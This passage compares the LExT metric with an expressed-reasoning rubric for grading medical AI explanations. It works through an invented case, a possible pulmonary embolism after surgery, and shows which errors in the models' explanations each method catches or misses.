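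### The invented case under LExT and the rubric

The table shows how LExT and the expressed-reasoning rubric would probably treat the woman's case if the question were whether she has a pulmonary embolism. LExT compares the model's explanation with the expert's reference explanation.

| Feature | LExT | Expressed-reasoning rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Q treats the clear X-ray as evidence for pneumonia | Missed | Caught, under validity |
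| One explanation mentions only the surgery | Partly caught | Caught, under completeness |
| P doesn't warn about bleeding | Missed | Caught only if the case authors listed it |
| P is correct but uses different words | Penalised | Not penalised |
| Model Two relied on the referral letter | Missed | Missed |

LExT would give Q nearly full marks for correctness, because Q uses the same medical terms as the reference and differs from it by one word. P says "operation", "calf" and "infection" where the reference says "surgery", "leg" and "pneumonia". If the program counts only exact matches, P's weight would be 0, and P's score would depend on the substitute question from Llama 70B. The explanation that mentions only the surgery would score somewhat lower on similarity, but it would lose little or nothing through the weight, which counts the terms in the model's explanation and ignores any it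 leaves out.

A rater using the expressed-reasoning rubric would notice Q's error if they knew what a clear X-ray means, but could reasonably grade the explanation's validity as 2 or 3. The rubric gives a 3 when one or two inferences are questionable but don't change the main conclusion, and a 2 when important conclusions don't follow from the evidence. One rater might choose 3 because Q still reaches the right diagnosis, and another might choose 2 because a doctor who believed Q might give the woman unnecessary antibiotics. The rubric therefore needs a study of how often raters agree before anyone relies on it.

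LExT is meant to measure faithfulness, but it probably wouldn't separate the two models. When the surgery and the leg finding are both deleted, Model One gives another answer and Model Two keeps its answer. Contextual faithfulness gives credit only for "unknown", so both would score 0. Even if Model One did say "unknown" at that point, it would still score 0, because removing one word at a time would leave it enough evidence to answer. One description in the study's appendix instead restores the words one at a time. Under that version, a cautious Model One would get some credit, because it would keep saying "unknown" until the surgery or the leg finding was back.

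The rubric isn't meant to measure faithfulness, and its developers recommend a separate experiment that changes the evidence. One part of the rubric could still expose Model Two on a different case. Raters score resistance to misleading suggestions when the case contains one, so the authors could write a version in which the referral letter wrongly suggests pneumonia. Model Two would probably agree with the letter and get the lowest grade. Its LExT score would also fall, because its explanation would no longer resemble the expert's, but the score wouldn't distinguish this error from any other wrong answer.
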